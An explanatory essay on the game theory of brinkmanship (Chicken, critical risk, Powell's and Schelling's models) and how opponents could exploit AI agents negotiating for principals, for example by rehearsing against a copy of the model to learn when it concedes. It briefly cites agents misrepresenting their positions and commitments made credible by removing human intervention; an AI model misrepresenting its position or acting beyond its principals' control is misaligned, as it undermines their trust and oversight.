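# AI Agents in Brinkmanship: Can Reckless or Precommitted Opponents Exploit Them?

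## What brinkmanship is, and what changes when an AI does the bargaining

Brinkmanship is bargaining in which one side deliberately raises the risk of a disaster for both sides, hoping the other will give way first. The word comes from Cold War diplomacy, where the disaster was nuclear war, but the same thing happens wherever failing to agree hurts everyone involved. A wage negotiation with a strike deadline is an ordinary example. During a strike, the company loses output and the workers lose pay. Both sides would prefer almost any settlement in the usual range to a long strike, and each knows this about the other, so each has a reason to refuse to concede until the last evening and let the other side worry.

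Negotiators usually bargain on someone else's behalf. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) described union officials who want $2 and expect management to counter with $1.60. They spend the weeks before the talks persuading their own members that the company can pay $2 and that only an incompetent negotiator would come back with much less. This takes away some of the officials' freedom to settle, so management faces a strike that the officials could not call off even if they wanted to. The members are the principal, the party whose interests are at stake, and the officials are the delegate, who bargains for the principal. The delegate is increasingly software. Zhang, Chen and colleagues note in *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* that agents built on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, now negotiate for users and firms. An AI agent that renegotiates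 a supply contract while the factory's stock of parts runs down is in much the same position as the union officials.

### A threat that leaves something to chance

A threat to cause a disaster is not believable if the disaster would also ruin the person making the threat. Schelling (1980) offered a solution in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. If one of two people in a rowing boat threatens to drown them both unless the other rows, the other will not take the threat seriously. If he starts rocking the boat, so that it may tip over whether he wants it to or not, the other has reason to worry, because someone who would never choose the disaster may still choose to make it more likely. Schelling defined brinkmanship as "the deliberate creation of a recognizable risk of war", a risk that its creator does not completely control. He pictured the brink as a curved slope that gets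 steeper and more slippery on the way down, where either climber may fall despite his best efforts and drag the other with him. On a sharp cliff edge with firm footing, neither could frighten the other by standing close, because there would be little risk of an accidental fall.

Schelling's purest example is a box with a roulette wheel inside that spins once a day and starts a total war if it lands on a certain number. Once the owner switches the box on, he has no further decisions to make and cannot stop it until the other side complies. Schelling added in a footnote that the tactic may be safer the more automatic the mechanism is, because the opponent then gains nothing by holding out to test the owner's nerve. He also saw that the odds must be small, because the risk begins as soon as the box is switched on. A box almost certain to go off on the first day would kill both parties before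 the other side could comply.

Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2019), in *We haven’t got but one more day*, a study of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, call brinkmanship a "deliberate and controlled loss of control". The threatener gives up control over whether the disaster happens but tries to keep control of its probability, which has to be high enough to sway the opponent and low enough for the threatener to bear. In the Cuban crisis, the attempt to control the probability went badly. President Kennedy put the chance of war at 20% on the day the American blockade began, and others say he later put it at between one in three and even. Much of the danger came from how subordinates carried out their orders. The US Navy mostly followed its standard blockade procedures despite explicit instructions to be less forceful, and a local Soviet commander read his orders more broadly than Moscow intended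 and shot down an American U-2 spy plane.

So imperfect delegates supplied much of the chance in the best-known case of brinkmanship. *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, an article in *International Security*, examines how emotion also brings chance into bargaining, in ways that Schelling's account does not predict. An AI delegate would have different sources of chance: the randomness in how language models usually pick their words, a misread message, or a bug. It is far from obvious whether opponents would notice these risks or find them frightening.

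### Chicken

Game theorists reduce the contest to a two-player game called Chicken, after the dare in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses face. Each player either yields or stands firm. Suppose there are 100 points to divide. If both players yield, they split the points. If only one yields, the other takes all 100, and if neither yields, both lose heavily. Each cell below gives the row player's payoff first.

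| | Other yields | Other stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Yield** | 50, 50 | 0, 100 |
| **Stand firm** | 100, 0 | −200, −200 |

An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. Chicken has two in which the players do not randomise, and in both, one player stands firm while the other yields. The player who yields gets 0 but would get −200 by standing firm too. The player who stands firm gets 100 and would get only 50 by yielding. Both yielding is not an equilibrium, since either player could then get 100 by standing firm. Each player prefers the equilibrium in which the other yields, but the payoffs don't determine which one they reach, so players use threats, reputations and commitments to try to make the other yield.

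There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which both players randomise. Let *p* be the probability that the opponent stands firm. Yielding then earns 50(1 − *p*) on average, and standing firm earns 100(1 − *p*) − 200*p*. A player is willing to randomise only if these are equal, which requires 50(1 − *p*) = 200*p*, or *p* = 0.2. If both players independently stand firm with this probability, disaster occurs in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of games. Each player averages 40 points, 10 fewer than if both yielded.

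If the disaster is five times worse, at −1000, the same condition gives *p* = 50/1050, or about 0.048, and both players stand firm together in only about 0.23% of games. The average payoff rises to roughly 47.6, so in this equilibrium a worse disaster leaves both players better off. This is little reassurance, because the other two equilibria do not change when the disaster gets worse, and a player who feels sure that the opponent will yield does best to stand firm however bad the disaster would be.

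### Commitment, credibility and cheap talk

A player who could prove in advance that it would stand firm would leave the opponent choosing between 0 and −200. Precommitment is an attempt to do this. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) defines a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action so that reversing it is impossible or costly, and calls it credible when others believe that the actor will follow through. A commitment can exist without being credible. A driver who secretly removes the steering wheel has made a commitment, but it can't persuade the other driver to swerve if that driver doesn't know about it.

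Schelling's example of a credible commitment uses a delegate. A buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house sends an agent whom a board of directors has authorised to pay no more than $16,000. The board cannot meet again for several months, and the seller knows all this, so the seller can either take $16,000 or keep the house. Schelling points out that this fails if the seller has already committed himself to $19,000. If the agent merely announced that $16,000 was the final offer, that would be cheap talk, meaning messages that bind nobody and require the sender to give up nothing. "I will not yield" is cheap talk whether or not the speaker means it, although *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term more narrowly, for an agent that misrepresents its position to get a deal. It matters whether a delegate can tell the board's resolution from the announcement, and whether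 it responds to them differently.

### Exploitability

A principal who sends in a delegate needs to know how exploitable it is. Exploitability is how much an opponent who has worked out the delegate's behaviour can gain, at the delegate's expense, by playing the best strategy against it. This is easy to define in zero-sum games such as two-player poker, where one side's winnings are exactly the other's losses. *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (2021) defines it as the expected payoff that a fully rational opponent can achieve above the value of the game, which is the result when both sides play perfectly.

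Chicken has no single value of that kind, because both players can do well or badly together, so the measurement needs another baseline. A simple one is the delegate's result against its own copy. A delegate is then exploitable if the opponent's best reply earns the opponent more than the copy got and leaves the delegate with less. A delegate that always yields earns 50 against its copy. Against an opponent that always stands firm it earns 0 and the opponent earns 100, so the opponent gains 50 and the delegate loses 50. With disaster at −200, other habits give these results:

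| Delegate stands firm | Delegate's payoff against its copy | Opponent's best reply | Opponent gets | Delegate gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 50 | Stand firm | 100 | 0 |
| 10% of the time | 47.5 | Stand firm | 70 | −20 |
| 20% | 40 | Either | 40 | −40 or 60 |
| 25% | 34.4 | Yield | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| Always | −200 | Yield | 0 | 100 |

Standing firm 10% of the time is worse for the delegate than never standing firm, because the opponent still does best by standing firm and the two now sometimes crash. At 20%, the mixed equilibrium, the opponent earns 40 whatever it does, so it gains nothing by exploiting the delegate. But an opponent that stands firm anyway, out of stubbornness or because it has committed itself in advance, cuts the delegate's payoff from 40 to −40. Equilibrium play would prevent this in a zero-sum game, where, as Hammond and colleagues note, it guarantees a certain payoff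 even if the other player departs from equilibrium. It gives no such guarantee in Chicken. The better results in the last two rows assume an opponent that knows how often the delegate stands firm and is free to give way.

Published measures score these cases differently. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) averages what each player could gain by switching to a best response while the others keep their strategies. Two delegates that always yield score 50 on this measure, which seems right. But pairing a delegate that always yields with an opponent that always stands firm gives a score of zero, because the two are in equilibrium, even though the opponent takes everything. For games that are not zero-sum, *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games* (2020) reports what a strategy earns against a best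 response, with ties broken in the strategy's favour. That measure would give the 20% delegate a score of 60 and leave out the −40.

Two other failures can be mistaken for exploitability. The first is a poor joint outcome. If two delegates always stand firm, each loses 200, but neither has exploited the other. Delay can also make the joint outcome worse. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply contracts, found that AI agents closed 98.9% of deals but kept only 66.2% of the possible surplus after the cost of delay. The second failure is weak haggling. Zhang and colleagues found that more capable agents extract more from weaker ones, but they may do so without any strategy tailored to the weaker agent.

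A principal can tell a weak negotiator from an exploitable one by comparing the delegate's results against ordinary opponents with its results against an opponent built to beat it. Poor results against both suggest a weak negotiator, while much worse results against the second suggest exploitability. This is roughly why *Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?* tests models against adversarial opponents and compares their play with equilibrium predictions instead of judging them on payoffs alone.

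### What is different about an AI delegate

If a union negotiates a strike through a commercial AI model, the other side may be able to rent the same model and rehearse the talks a thousand times overnight, which is impossible with a human negotiator. In Chicken, a thousand runs would estimate how often the delegate stands firm to within about 2.5 percentage points. That is easily precise enough to tell the 10% row of the table from the 25% row, and those two rows call for opposite replies. Running that many negotiations is feasible, since *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) reports about 120,000 between AI agents whose designers kept revising their instructions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists this danger as policy exploitation, in which one agent finds a flaw in the other and builds a strategy around it.

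The opponent may not know which model it faces, though, and it almost certainly lacks the principal's private instructions, which could change the delegate's behaviour a lot. The principal can also run the same tests first. So a lot depends on whether a model's habits in these contests persist when its instructions or version change, and whether they are large enough to be worth anyone's effort.

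Software can also make a commitment easier to prove. Schelling remarked that a party can show its true costs by opening audited books, whereas a person's resolve leaves nothing to audit. A program with a hard price limit is closer to the books, since the other side can in principle read it. A language model is harder to check, because reading its billions of internal numbers does not readily reveal what it will do at a deadline. Even a readable program is a weak commitment if the principal can change it, as principals usually can. The buyer's agent was convincing only because the board could not meet. Hammond and colleagues conclude that some commitments are credible only to the extent that no human can intervene, which gives principals a reason to remove themselves. They cite the Soviet Perimeter system, or "Dead Hand", designed to guarantee a nuclear launch if the leadership could no longer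 order one. They also warn of the opposite mistake, in which an agent commits itself to an inflexible cooperative course that others then exploit, as the delegate that always yields does.

In a strike, the union's members lose pay and its officials may lose their jobs, but an AI delegate loses nothing when bargaining breaks down. In a footnote on right of way in traffic, Schelling suggested, not altogether seriously, that the winner may be the driver who first becomes "fully and visibly insured", since that driver no longer has a reason to avoid the accident and the other must give way. An AI delegate might have the same advantage. But its principal is not insured, and the delegate's behaviour will depend on how much weight its training and instructions happen to give to disaster.

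The payoffs above can be used to estimate how much a principal loses when its delegate gives disaster the wrong weight. With disaster at −200, standing firm is better than yielding only if the opponent's chance of standing firm is below 20%. This ceiling is a simple case of what bargaining theorists call critical risk. If the delegate acts as though disaster were only −50, its ceiling rises to 50%. It will then stand firm against an opponent who does so 30% of the time, which earns the principal 10 on average, when yielding would have earned 35. If the delegate instead treats disaster as −1000, it will yield to an opponent who stands firm only 10% of the time, which earns 45 on average, when standing firm would have earned 70. In both examples, the principal loses an average of 25 points per game. Asking a model is unlikely to reveal which mistake it makes, since its answer would also be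 cheap talk, so the principal has to watch what it does when the other side refuses to yield.

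## How a shared risk of disaster moves a bargain

Suppose the other side in a brinkmanship contest is already standing firm. A party that concedes gets some value *C* for certain. If it holds out and wins, it gets *W*, and if disaster strikes first, it gets *D*. With a probability *r* of disaster, holding out is worth (1 − *r*)*W* + *rD* on average, which is at least as good as conceding as long as

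*r* ≤ (*W* − *C*) / (*W* − *D*).

The right-hand side is the party's critical risk. If winning is worth 100, conceding 0 and disaster −200, the critical risk is 100/300, or one third. The ceiling in ordinary Chicken is lower, at 20%, because the players there choose simultaneously and a player who yields gets 50 if the other yields too.

If a principal has these payoffs but its delegate scores disaster at −900, the delegate's critical risk is 100/1000, or 10%. When an opponent creates an 11% risk, the delegate expects 0.89 × 100 − 0.11 × 900 = −10 from holding out and 0 from conceding, so it concedes. If the opponent's own disaster payoff is −200, winning at an 11% risk is worth 67 to it, and it would accept a risk about three times as high. The principal would have wanted its delegate to accept that much risk too.

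A small risk of disaster can shift a bargain over large stakes. In *A Theory of Brinkmanship Conflicts and Commitments*, Schwarz and Sonin model an aggressor who demands concessions under threat of war. They find that the aggressor's bargaining power increases dramatically if it can take a visible step that leads to war with some probability.

The opponent can also lower the delegate's critical risk by asking for less. If it offers 40 points instead of 0, the delegate has only 60 more to win, and its critical risk falls from 10% to 6%. The economist Rasmusen built a bargaining model on the same intuition, that whoever has the bigger share loses more from a breakdown and so has less reason to be tough.

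A delegate that judges the disaster correctly can still have a low limit because it dislikes risk. Economists often represent this by valuing an outcome of *x* points at (1 − e^(−η*x*))/η, where a positive η means aversion to risk, a negative η means a taste for it, and η close to zero means indifference. With outcomes of 100, 0 and −200, an η of 0.01 lowers the critical risk from 33% to 9%, and an η of −0.01 raises it to 67%. An opponent only needs to know the limit, not whether it comes from fearing the disaster too much or from a general dislike of gambling.

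### Risk that builds up

In most real contests the danger accumulates. If each round without agreement carries a 5% chance of disaster, the total risk over five rounds is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Looking ahead from the start, a delegate that accepts a total risk of at most 10% would agree to two rounds (9.75%) but not three (14.3%), while an opponent with a limit of one third would agree to seven.

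The calculation changes once the contest is under way, because the risk a party has already survived no longer matters. A delegate that has come through two rounds faces a new 5% risk in the third. If it expects the opponent to give up after that round, holding out is worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 900 = 50, so it should continue. But a delegate that reasons this way every round will never concede. After 20 rounds it will have run a total risk of 64%, although it would have refused a risk of 11% taken all at once.

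It wrongly assumes each time that the opponent is about to quit. To do better, it needs to estimate how long the opponent will last, and most of the theory of brinkmanship is about how the two sides form such estimates.

### What each side knows about the other

Robert Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, modelled a crisis in which the risk rises with time and each side decides only when to quit. If each side knows the other's critical risk, which Powell calls its resolve, the less resolved side knows that the other will outlast it. It concedes immediately rather than run a risk for nothing, so the more resolved side wins and neither side runs any risk. The same happens if neither side knows the exact figures but both know whose resolve is higher.

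Crises happen when it is unclear which side is more resolved. Each side may then think it is probably the more resolved one and hold on, hoping the other will back down. As the other keeps refusing, each learns that its opponent is more resolved than it first thought, until one backs down or the disaster happens. Powell compares this to an auction in which the bids are levels of risk. The higher bidder wins, but both sides run the risk set by the lower bid, because both are exposed to the danger until one backs down.

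A side in this position should quit well before the danger reaches its critical risk. Going all the way to the limit is worthwhile only if it guarantees victory, and here it buys only a better chance of victory. In Powell's baseline case, each side thinks there is an even chance that the other's critical risk is 10% or less. If conceding is worth 0 and *x* is the value of winning divided by the cost of disaster, Powell's solution then simplifies to

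risk at which a side quits = 1 − 2^(−*x*√*x*).

The delegate that scores disaster at −900 has an *x* of 100/900 and quits when the risk reaches about 2.5%, while a party that scores disaster at −200 has an *x* of 0.5 and holds on until about 22%. The opponent often quits first, so the risk a side actually runs is lower still. Powell puts it at about 1.5% for a side whose critical risk is 10%.

In this model, reputation matters as well as resolve. When a side is believed to be tough, it can push harder and does better on average, while its opponent pushes less and does worse. The danger is greatest when an opponent looks neither very weak nor very tough, because at either extreme both sides can guess who will win, and one of them gives way early. Powell's figures depend on beliefs chosen for convenience and on payoffs that stay fixed throughout the crisis, and he offers them only as illustrations.

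According to Powell's summary, Nalebuff's *Brinkmanship and Nuclear Deterrence* (1986) showed that if a crisis becomes dangerous more quickly, the two sides quit sooner and run the same total risk. But this depends on both of them tracking the risk itself. A delegate told to hold out for five rounds runs a 23% risk if each round carries 5% and a 41% risk if each carries 10%, so an opponent who can speed up the crisis can decide how much danger the delegate faces. In Powell's 2003 model, neither side can speed up the crisis. In a later model, Powell lets a challenger choose how much military power to use, with more power bringing more risk, and finds that the challenger uses less when the defender is likely to be the more resolved side.

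Dixit and colleagues model the Cuban missile crisis as a similar contest, in which each of the thirteen days is a round of Chicken and neither side knows how badly the other would suffer from war. Winning has a payoff of 1, backing down has a payoff of −1, and war brings each side a privately known loss between 0 and 10. The critical risk is therefore 2/(1 + war loss), which is 18% for a side with the maximum loss. A side that would lose less from war than from backing down never concedes, and they assume that one side in ten is of this type. The daily chance of disaster starts at 1%, passes 20% in the middle of the crisis and then climbs steeply.

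In Dixit and colleagues' solution, the softest types concede first, so each day of defiance is evidence of a tougher opponent. By the last two days only very tough types remain, and the chance of a concession falls sharply just as the danger is rising fastest. The cumulative probability of disaster is nearly 60%. The inputs are informed guesses, as Dixit and colleagues say, but the pattern makes sense without them. A delegate that takes a long standoff as a sign that the other side is about to concede probably has it backwards.

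*Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (Powell, 1988) analysed a crisis as sequential bargaining and found that the more resolved side may lose. A side can become less likely to win as its resolve increases, and correcting the two sides' misperceptions can make a crisis more dangerous. So a principal can't assume that a tougher delegate will always get it more, or that publishing the delegate's true limit will make a crisis less dangerous.

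Powell's 2003 article is mainly about missile defence, but its analysis is also relevant to delegates that care too little about disaster. A defence that would stop some missiles reduces the damage from a nuclear attack, so the country that owns it rationally pushes harder in a crisis. In Powell's examples, this makes an attack on that country more likely unless the defence is almost perfect. The country still gains on average, because it gets its way more often and suffers less if the attack comes. A delegate that scores disaster at −50 when its principal would lose 200 behaves as though the principal had a defence that was 75% effective. It bargains harder and raises the risk of disaster, but the principal would still lose the full 200 if disaster came.

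### Giving in once

These models end with the first concession, but suppliers and customers, or unions and employers, bargain repeatedly and remember who gave way. *Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information and Risk Preference* (Hwang, 2025) studies a game that never ends, in which a proposer makes an offer in every period and a vetoer accepts or rejects it. The disaster is a rejection, which gives both of them zero for that period. An earlier version of the paper (Hwang, 2024) suggests the example of a strike with no production and no wages. The proposer doesn't know the lowest offer that would leave the vetoer better off than rejecting, and the vetoer doesn't know how much the proposer can give.

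Suppose an employer and a union bargain over wages every year, with figures made up for illustration. The lowest wage the union will accept is either 10, if it is weak, or 50, if it is tough. Hwang's model also has a middle type of union, which behaves like the tough one here. The employer can afford either 20 or 60, with equal probability, and the union cares half as much about each year as about the one before. In the equilibrium with brinkmanship, the employer opens with an offer that only a weak union will accept. If the union accepts, the employer knows it is weak and offers 10 in every later year. If the union refuses, both sides lose the gains from a first-year deal, and an employer that can afford 60 then offers 50.

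The weak union knows that accepting the opening offer will reveal that it is weak. By refusing, it would have a one-in-two chance of getting 50 instead of 10 in all later years, which is worth 0.5 × 40 × (½ + ¼ + ...) = 20 to it today. It will therefore accept only an opening offer of at least 30, three times what it would accept if the employer already knew it was weak. Even an employer that can afford only 20 makes this offer, taking a loss in the first year to learn whether the union is weak.

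The more the union cares about the future, the more the employer has to pay for its secret. If the union values each year at 90% of the one before, the tactic can work only if the union thinks there is less than a one-in-nine chance that the employer can afford 50. Otherwise the payment would exceed the tough union's price, and the employer would do better to offer 50 at once. Hwang takes this as a reason brinkmanship so often fails between parties with a long relationship. During the US government shutdown of 2018–2019, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi made a similar argument against funding President Trump's border wall, saying that if the shutdown got him what he wanted, he would do it again.

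Whether the employer tries brinkmanship depends on its attitude to risk, because it is gambling a year's output on the union being weak. Using the same exponential formula for risk attitudes as above, Hwang shows that the brinkmanship equilibrium exists only if the proposer is willing enough to gamble, and that a more cautious proposer makes safe offers instead. In the case Hwang plots, the proposer tries brinkmanship only if it is clearly risk-seeking (an η of about −0.32 or lower). The vetoer's attitude to risk matters little because the vetoer never makes a threat in this game. Earlier researchers disagreed about whether risk aversion is a handicap. Hwang cites Alvin Roth for the view that it is, and Martin Osborne for a case in which it can help when the two sides are in different positions.

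Hwang then lets the vetoer defend itself by announcing a threshold before bargaining starts and refusing even to look at lower offers. In the equilibrium that Hwang analyses, every type of vetoer sets the threshold at the most that a rich proposer could pay, which is 60 in the example. A rich employer pays 60 every year, and a poor one never reaches a deal. The weak union therefore has an even chance of gaining 50 a year, which averages 25 a year. A threshold of 20, which both kinds of employer can meet, would give it a certain gain of 10 a year. In this example, the high threshold is at least as good for the weak union as long as the chance of facing a rich employer is at least 20%.

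This protects the union because its threshold is the same whatever its true minimum is. An employer that learned the true minimum would gain nothing, since it still could not get a lower offer through. But the result depends on the strict assumption that the vetoer can abandon its threshold altogether but can never lower it a little. Hwang concedes that the equilibrium might not survive if the vetoer could make small reductions. The other weakness is that the disaster is mild. In a failed year the union loses that year's deal, and the parties meet again the next year. If the first failure could bankrupt the employer, a threshold that makes negotiations fail half the time would look much less attractive.

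### Do-or-die threats

A negotiator may also threaten to end the talks. *Political Brinkmanship and Compromise* (Herrera, Macé and Núñez, 2023) models this kind of bargaining between two parties, motivated by Brexit and the fights over the US debt ceiling. In each period, a possible deal comes up at random, and it takes effect only if both parties accept it. If either refuses, there is a small fixed chance of a crisis that leaves both worse off than having no deal. Otherwise they wait for another proposal, and any eventual deal is worth slightly less because of the delay.

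A possible crisis makes the parties less choosy overall, so agreement becomes more likely in every period. Whether they benefit depends on how choosy they were before. If λ is the probability that the next proposal succeeds, the parties' average payoff is 1 − λ + λ², which is lowest when λ is 50%. Raising λ from 62% to 70% therefore makes them better off, but raising it from 10% to 27% makes them worse off.

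In this model, parties reject most proposals only when they are patient and so lose little by waiting. This explains the second case, which is surprising because a threat might seem most useful in such a severe deadlock. Patient parties gain little when the threat speeds up agreement, and every rejected proposal adds another chance of a crisis. The table applies Herrera and colleagues' formulas to one of their examples, in which each period of delay reduces the value of a deal by 1%. A crisis is worth −0.2 to one party and −0.8 to the other, and the average deal is worth 1 to each.

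| | No threat | 5% chance of crisis after each refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a proposal succeeds | 10% | 27% |
| Chance that talks end in crisis | 0 | 12% |
| Average payoff of the two parties | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Party hurt less by a crisis | 0.91 | 1.06 |
| Party hurt more by a crisis | 0.91 | 0.55 |

The party with less to lose therefore has a reason to make the threat, even though the threat does damage overall. Herrera and colleagues point out that this advantage could be a matter of perception, for example if one party expects voters to blame it less. A delegate that exaggerates the harm a crisis would do would needlessly put its principal in the bottom row of the table.

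This model simplifies a lot by assuming that the chance of a crisis is fixed and small, that the parties don't write their own proposals, and that nobody has secrets or learns anything over time. It also assumes that the threat is believable, so it explains who would want such a threat better than it explains how anyone manages to make one.

### Caution and predictability

In most of these models, a party's limit is private, and the opponent has to take a risk or give something up to discover it. An opponent who can rehearse against a copy of an AI delegate may not have to do either. If the delegate always concedes above a certain level of risk and never below it, the opponent can find that level to within one percentage point in seven rehearsals by halving the range each time. A less consistent delegate would require more rehearsals.

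Hwang's result about giving in looks worse for a delegate that its opponent can rehearse against. The weak union got 30 in the first year because its acceptance gave the employer information. An employer that had already learned the union's minimum from rehearsals would offer 10 straight away. The threshold holds up better because it makes the union's minimum useless to the employer. However, this works only if the delegate keeps to the threshold, and the employer can test that in rehearsal too. Rehearsal adds little to the do-or-die model, where both sides already know each other's payoffs.

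Powell's model can separate what a delegate loses by being cautious from what it loses by being predictable. The table below uses his baseline beliefs and compares a cautious delegate with a firmer one. The fourth column gives the share of opponents who would outlast the delegate if they knew only what Powell's players know. The last column gives the share who would outlast it if they had learned exactly when it quits, without the delegate knowing they had learned this.

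| Delegate's critical risk | Quits when risk reaches | Average risk it runs in ordinary play | Outlasted by, in ordinary play | Outlasted by, if the opponent knows when it quits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5% | 1.5% | 50% | 72% |
| 33% | 22% | 8% | 23% | 33% |

The cautious delegate loses to half of its ordinary opponents even when its caution is secret. The firmer delegate loses to fewer than a quarter but runs about five times the risk of disaster. When opponents know that the cautious delegate will quit at 2.5%, it loses to 72% of them. Only the increase from 50% to 72% is due to exploitation, and the rest is due to weak bargaining. The additional winners have critical risks between 2.5% and 10%, so they are more cautious than the delegate, but they can outwait it because they know when it will quit. The firmer delegate has the same problem on a smaller scale.

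Opponents in this model exploit the delegate by predicting when it will give way. A more cautious delegate gives way sooner, so more opponents can hold out until then, and they run less risk while waiting. But predictability is not always bad for the delegate, because in both versions of the table, an opponent who knows that it cannot outlast the delegate has no reason to start the contest.

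## What precommitment and apparent recklessness can gain

An opponent that knows when a delegate will give way can wait until then. It may also be able to use precommitment or apparent recklessness to make the delegate give way sooner, by changing what the delegate expects to happen if nobody yields. A party that precommits makes standing firm its best remaining choice, while a party that seems reckless keeps all its options and tries to look likely to choose badly among them. Real threats often mix the two tactics, but the tactics fail for different reasons.

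### Throwing away the steering wheel

The usual example of precommitment is a driver in Chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window where the other driver can see it. The other driver should then yield. Schelling makes the same point with a driver who speeds up until he can no longer stop. He borrows the legal idea of the "last clear chance". Before an accident, there is usually a time when either party could still prevent it, and one may lose that power before the other. A party commits by deliberately and visibly losing that power first, leaving the other side to prevent the accident.

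Most commitments are easier to undo than throwing away a steering wheel. Schelling's house buyer, who would pay up to $20,000, could bet a third party $5,000 that he will pay no more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 in all, so the seller can take $16,000 or keep the house. But the seller can also offer the third party, who collects nothing if the house sells for $16,000, a small sum to cancel the bet. The bet then only moves the negotiation to the third party. A company whose software cannot go above a certain price has the same weakness if the other side can reach an employee authorized to change the limit.

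The tactic also fails if the other side doesn't learn of the commitment in time. Schelling imagines a society in which the words "cross my heart" are absolutely binding, so whoever makes the first firm offer wins. If people there bargain by letter and an offer binds its writer once signed, two offers can cross in the post and commit both writers to incompatible demands. Someone known to be unable to receive letters has an advantage, because no earlier letter could have stopped him from signing his own.

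Committing after the other side has committed makes things worse. In the game of chicken, a driver who throws out his steering wheel after the other driver has done so makes the crash certain. Some targets don't respond to commitments at all. Schelling notes that a threat of mutual destruction cannot deter an adversary who fails to understand it, or who cannot control the people he represents. A simple purchasing program with a fixed price cap is an adversary of this kind, because its decision doesn't depend on whether the seller can still lower his price. A seller who commits to a price above the cap loses the sale.

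Once a threat has failed, both sides would like to undo the commitment behind it. They may fail because different ways of undoing it lead to different outcomes and they disagree about which to use. Schelling suggests giving the opponent an excuse, such as an argument that a moderate concession is consistent with his vow.

### When both sides try to commit

In Vincent Crawford's 1982 model, both sides announce demands simultaneously. If the demands are incompatible, each side privately learns how much it would lose by backing down, then either accepts the other's offer or holds out. According to the summary in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011), the two sides may fail to agree, and when backing down is unlikely to bring a large loss, every equilibrium includes some risk of disagreement.

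That is surprising, since commitments that seldom hold ought to do little harm. A simplified version with the usual Chicken payoffs shows how the harm comes about. Suppose that an attempt to commit works 10% of the time and otherwise leaves the player free. A free player yields to a committed one, and two free players split evenly. If the opponent isn't trying to commit, trying earns 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 50 = 55, against 50 for not trying. If the opponent is trying, a player who also tries earns

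0.01 × (−200) + 0.09 × 100 + 0.81 × 50 = 47.5,

and one who doesn't earns 0.9 × 50 = 45. So each player should try whatever the other does. Both then average 47.5 when they could have had 50, and 1% of games end in disaster.

The same reasoning applies whenever an attempt to commit succeeds less than 20% of the time. Above 20%, a player who expects the opponent to try does better by holding back, so deciding whether to commit becomes another game of Chicken. Technology that made commitments more reliable could therefore make people more hesitant to attempt them, but it would also make simultaneous attempts much more damaging.

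Greedy demands can also backfire by giving the other player a reason to stick to its commitment. Suppose that failing to agree is worth 0 and that a player would lose 30 points by retreating from its own announced demand. If the opponent demands 60 of the 100 points, retreating leaves the player with 40 − 30 = 10, so it gives way. If the opponent demands 80, retreating leaves 20 − 30 = −10, which is worse than failing to agree, so the player holds out.

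### Burning bridges or burning money

A party can make its resolve believable by penalising its own retreat, or by spending money up front that only a resolved party would think worth spending. Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Signals for Deterrence*, call these burning bridges and burning money. In their model, a challenger decides whether to attack something a defender holds, and if it attacks, the defender fights or backs down. Without either measure, a resolved defender would fight and an unresolved one would back down, but the challenger can't tell which it faces. The defender loses burned money whatever happens next, but suffers the penalty of a burned bridge, such as a leader's humiliation after breaking a public vow, only if the challenger attacks and the defender backs down.

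They also propose a way for the defender to burn less money. Before learning how resolved it will be, the defender publicly commits to a rule for which signal it will send in each case, but it remains free to fight or back down later. Since the rule prevents an unresolved defender from copying a resolved one, the signals only need to be visibly different, not expensive.

The table applies their formulas to one of their examples. The prize is worth 3 to a resolved defender and 0.8 to an unresolved one, and the two types are equally likely. War reduces the defender's payoff by 1.5, and the defender wins 60% of the time. A third of challengers would attack even if they were sure the defender would fight.

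| Defender's method | Average payoff | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| Burn money | 0.78 | 17% |
| Burn money by a rule fixed in advance | 1.00 | 17% |
| Burn a small bridge (backing down costs 0.6) | 0.73 | 29% |
| Burn a large bridge (backing down costs at least 1.02) | 1.15 | 33% |

A large bridge forces even an unresolved defender to fight. This deters every challenger who can be deterred, and the defender never incurs the penalty. But the remaining third of challengers always meet a fight, so war is twice as likely as with burned money. With a small bridge, unresolved defenders sometimes bluff, so some challengers attack hoping to call a bluff but run into a resolved defender. In this example, a small bridge is the defender's worst choice and almost as dangerous as a large one. Sawada and colleagues note that there is little evidence that the penalty for breaking a public vow is usually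 large enough to bind leaders.

Under the advance rule, average spending is lowest if the rarer kind of defender burns the money. When 80% of defenders are resolved, the unresolved ones should therefore burn money, and burning none should signal resolve. In the example above, this cuts average spending from 0.43 to 0.02. Sawada and colleagues suggest that laws or automated systems could hold a state to its rule, but they leave for later research the case where the defender can override the system, as the principal of an AI delegate usually can.

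### Looking reckless

Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, listed four ways to make a costly threat plausible. The threatener can bind himself, put up a forfeit, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear to be irrational. Appearing irrational requires no contract or machinery. In Schelling's example, a man who knocks on a door and says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot.

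A threat can work even if the target thinks the threatener is probably sane. McManus (2019), in *Revisiting the Madman Theory*, quotes a 1959 lecture in which Ellsberg described a blackmailer who seems "at least 1% likely to do anything". In Chicken with disaster at −200, a 1% chance is far too small, because the target should yield only if the other player is more than 20% likely to stand firm. If disaster were worse than −4,950 for the target, though, 1% would be enough. A slight appearance of madness is therefore most effective when the loss from disaster is much larger than the prize, as in a nuclear crisis.

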